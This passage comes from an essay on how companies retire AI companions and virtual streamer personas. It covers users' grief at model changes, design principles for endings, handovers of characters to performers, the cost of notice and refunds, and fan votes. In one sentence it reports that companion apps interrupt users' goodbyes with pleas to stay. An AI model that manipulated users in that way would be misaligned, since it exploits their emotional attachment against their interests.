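The count of more than 80,000 posts about endings is probably much too high. When the researchers tested the AI model on 500 posts they had read themselves, it flagged 68, 27 of them wrongly. They judged that 10 per cent of the sample concerned an ending, which would mean about 31,000 posts in all. The findings about how people cope do not depend on this count, because they come from posts that the researchers read.

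People's responses depended heavily on whether they thought the loss was final. Those who believed they could recover the companion tended to keep trying. One user repeatedly loaded saved conversations into new chats, watched the character fail each time, and described being addicted to a "cyclical sequence of pain". People who considered the loss permanent were more likely to reflect on the relationship, accept that it was over and move on.

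Users who ended the relationship themselves also seemed to find closure more easily, although there were fewer of them. One set strict rules, including no last message and no replacement character. Another wrote that the companion had helped them realise they were transgender and come out to people offline, and that they then left to live that life. But people who choose to leave are presumably readier than those who lose a companion against their will, so asking unwilling users to end the relationship themselves might not make them any calmer. Each post also captures a single moment, so the study cannot follow anyone from loss to recovery.

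The finding on finality seems to conflict with the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, in which the option to return to the old version reduced mourning. This may be because their participants imagined an option that worked, while the Reddit users were looking for a way around a change. An owner should therefore either offer the old version or say plainly that it will not return. OpenAI did something in between when it restored GPT-4o without an end date, which gave campaigners reason to hope that more protest would save it again.

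The MIT team turned its findings into four design principles and drew mock-ups of an app that follows them:

- An ending should be explicit, and users should be able to choose it. In the mock-ups the companion is a cloud, which everyone expects to disperse. It might suggest finishing after a shy user has contacted a friend.
- The app should help people move forward as well as mourn, for example by reviewing what they learned and inviting them to try something new.
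- Role-play should be practice for dealing with people, with a visible label and an exit button, so that users are less likely to become attached to the fictional character.
- The companion should direct users towards human relationships, for instance by helping them write a message to a friend.

The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested these designs and that some users have no accepting friends or family to turn to. Most of the designs are for building new companions and would do little for someone who has regarded a Replika as a husband for five years. That person might feel insulted if a cloud congratulated them on their growth. Only the first principle carries over easily to a celebrity with a million fans.

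Some of the team's more practical suggestions would suit a wider range of personas. A company could run the old and new models side by side for a while, assess how users are likely to react before making a change, and let the character mention the coming change in conversation. An AI celebrity could announce its own retirement in a final concert, but the owner would write the farewell and could use it to sell something. De Freitas and colleagues found that companion apps already interrupt users' everyday goodbyes with pleas to stay, so a good farewell should not ask the user for anything.

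### Old versions, records and new homes

The statistical evidence is stronger for practical help than for notice. Do and colleagues found that, at the start of a disruption, the odds of lonely language rose about 49 per cent more where a company offered no help than where it offered some, with a plausible range from 7 per cent to more than double. Depressive language rose about 8 per cent more. However, the researchers counted refunds, exported chats, farewells, mental health resources and access to an old version all as help, so the results don't show which of them made the difference.

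Keeping the old version available is the closest an owner can come to not making the change. It can be expensive, and it is the wrong remedy if the old version was dangerous. An owner who is changing models only to save money could keep the old one available for a fixed period, such as six months, and announce the end date at the start.

Letting users export their records is much cheaper. Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi, offered this when it shifted its focus to business customers. The user caught in the cycle of failed revivals also had an archive, which suggests that saved chats can prolong grief as well as preserve memories. Adults should still be able to decide for themselves whether to keep their chats, and a company that deletes them takes away that choice.

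Users also try to move their companions without the company's help. One told the forum that a character who started on ChatGPT now ran on Kindroid, another companion service. Another managed only a partial "reincarnation" on Google's Gemini. Even Doubao's official transfer did not carry over the characters' memory. Before users start a transfer, an owner should tell them which parts of the character will and will not move.

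A company can also release software that lets others keep a character going. Embodied, which made Moxie, a companion robot for children aged five to ten, closed after a funding round collapsed. It released OpenMoxie, which was meant to keep the robot's basic functions working without the company's servers, but this helped only families who could install it. A case study cited by Do and colleagues found that the shutdown placed a heavy emotional and technical burden on families.

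Keeping an archive online suits celebrities better than companions, because the celebrities' recordings are already public. A sensible default would be to leave the videos up unless a music licence expires or the performer wants old material removed, and to announce a date before taking any down, so that fans do not have to rush as Rushia's did.

### Nextopia and other handovers

Horipro's closure of Nextopia combines several of these measures. Horipro gave 30 days' notice, and its arrangements besides the transfer of the characters to their performers appear in Watagee News' *『ねくすとぴあ』12月31日で終了！所属ライバーは全員個人活動へ* (2026):

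- Fans' YouTube memberships will switch over between 14 and 25 December. They may stop working for a few hours or days and will then generally renew automatically.
- Events already on the calendar will mostly go ahead.
- The shop will take orders until 30 December and deliver them after the closure.
- Fans can send letters and presents until 22 January.
- Horipro's rules on fan works apply until 31 December, after which each performer will set their own.
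- There will be no refunds or compensation.

Refusing refunds is easier to defend here than in most closures, because members keep the same character on the same channel. The performers face more uncertainty. The newest three gave their first streams on 8 August, and Horipro announced the closure less than four months later. According to わたげーニュース, the site's pages about the performers disappeared the day before the announcement, so some fans may have already guessed.

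Horipro is handing its performers characters that did not earn enough to support its project. One person streaming from home needs much less income than an agency with staff, so the characters could still be viable, but the performers will have to pay for new artwork, deal with harassment and organise merchandise themselves. It is unclear how many will still be streaming in a year.

An agency does not need to be wealthy to hand characters over to their performers. The Indonesian agency YumeLive closed on 31 December 2024, about a day after announcing the closure, and gave its performers their characters, channels and accounts. Kaori Nusantara's *Indonesian VTuber Agency YumeLive Concludes Their VTuber Operations* reports that existing merchandise stayed on sale until it ran out, after which performers could make more. VAllure, an English-language agency, announced its closure and shut down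 on the same day in June 2026, without giving a reason. It released the characters free of charge and said it had paid out all the money from donation streams, according to Siliconera's *Vtuber Agency VAllure Shuts Down, Gives Members Their IPs* (2026). Fans had no time to prepare, but they had less to lose than Rushia's fans.

An agency can keep providing some services for a while after it closes. Production Kawaii closed in November 2024 and its performers became independent, but it continued to handle fan letters and gifts and sell merchandise, according to Siliconera's *Production Kawaii Agency Closing, Vtubers Going Indie* (2024).

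Handing a persona over to its performer works only if the performer wants to continue. An AI persona has no performer, so its owner would have to choose another recipient. The owner could give the public a permanent licence, as Crypton did with Miku's illustrations. Fans could then keep making songs and pictures, but nobody would be responsible for running the character, and if the licence were broad enough to allow commercial use, scammers could use the character's face in advertisements.

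A charitable foundation could hold the name, the recordings and the software, allow fan works and refuse advertisements. It would need a steady income, because running a chatbot for thousands of people costs much more than storing videos. It would also need rules on who appoints its board, since a board that the old owner chose might sell the character back. The transfer should happen while the owner is financially healthy, because creditors can often challenge a gift made shortly before a bankruptcy.

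### What notice and refunds cost

Suppose a persona has 40,000 members paying $5 a month and 10,000 paying $50 a year. Monthly revenue is about $242,000, with $200,000 from the monthly members and about $42,000 from the annual members. If the annual members have half their year left on average and the owner closes the persona today, it owes them 10,000 × $25, or $250,000, which is about one month's revenue. This estimate assumes that monthly members have just used up their month, and it ignores the platform's share.

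Now suppose the owner gives 90 days' notice and stops selling and renewing annual memberships. If memberships expire evenly through the year, 2,500 run out before the closure. The other 7,500 have an average of four and a half months left, worth $18.75 each. Refunds fall by about $109,000, to about $141,000, because members have received more of the service they paid for.

The owner also keeps collecting monthly fees but has to pay for three more months of staff, streaming and computing. The table shows the monthly running cost at which giving notice breaks even.

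| Monthly members who leave at the announcement | Monthly fees over 90 days | Saving on refunds | Break-even running cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $600,000 | $109,000 | $236,000 |
| Half | $300,000 | $109,000 | $136,000 |
| All | $0 | $109,000 | $36,000 |

An owner who closes a persona that still makes money, perhaps to concentrate on another, could therefore give 90 days' notice at little or no cost. Notice is expensive when the persona is losing money. With running costs of $300,000 a month, 90 days' notice would leave the owner $191,000 worse off than closing at once, even if every monthly member stayed, and $491,000 worse off if half left. Thirty days' notice would cost about $60,000 if everyone stayed. These losses are a reason for a struggling company to give shorter notice, but not to close overnight.

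Some annual members may ask for refunds as soon as they hear the news. Even if all of them did, the total would be $250,000, the same as for a sudden closure. An owner uncomfortable with charging people during a farewell could waive the last month's fee, which would cost at most $200,000.

A company that spends annual fees as they arrive may have nothing left to refund when it closes. In this example, it could avoid this by keeping about $250,000 in a separate account and spending each month's share only after providing that month's service. The simplest precaution is to stop charging by the time the persona retires. When two performers at the Japanese agency re;BON graduate on 31 December, their paid memberships will end the same day, according to Watagee News' *re;BONの神圭アガリと猫乃にゃたが卒業へ！12月31日で活動終了* (2026).

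No study has measured whether refunds ease fans' grief. Refunds are still worth paying, because fans should not lose money as well as the character, but an owner should not expect a $25 refund to make up for a sudden ending.

### Should fans have a vote?

Letting fans veto a VTuber's retirement would take away the performer's freedom to leave. Even consulting fans beforehand would turn the performer's private decision into a public campaign, and some fans already harass performers for leaving. The agency should consult the performer instead.

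When COVER ended group activities at Holostars, the male branch of its hololive business, because the branch was not sustainable, it discussed the future with each performer individually, according to Anime News Network. Six of the 12 performers decided to end their streaming activities in June or July 2026, and the other six continued. A single vote by fans would probably not have produced an arrangement that suited each performer.

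Although no one would have to perform, a fan veto over retiring an AI persona would force its owner to keep paying for it. The owner in the example with running costs of $300,000 a month would lose about $700,000 a year for as long as the fans refused. Investors would avoid funding new personas on those terms, or owners would write contracts that made the veto meaningless. A better protection would be for the owner to give fans or a foundation a few months to make an offer for the persona before deleting it.

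A veto over retuning would burden the owner less, but it would have to exclude urgent safety fixes. Deciding who could vote would also be hard. If only paying members could, they would control a character that many more people follow for free. An open vote would favour organised campaigners, such as those who fought for GPT-4o. Inviting a random sample of members to vote would be fairer than an open vote.

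Performers have a stronger claim to a veto. An agency that wants to put someone else behind the avatar, or train a voice generator on the old streams, should need the original performer's consent. Fans would benefit too, since replacing the performers went badly for both Kizuna AI and the Game Club Project.

Fans are well placed to judge whether a character still seems like itself. Before switching models, a studio could show a few hundred of them unlabelled replies from the old and new versions and ask which ones sound like the character. If most fans can't tell the difference, the change is probably safe to make with ordinary notice. If the new replies don't sound like the character to them, the studio can adjust the instructions or keep the old model for longer. A short test would miss some problems, such as lost memories or a joke that becomes tiresome after a month, so the studio should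 be able to switch back for some time afterward.
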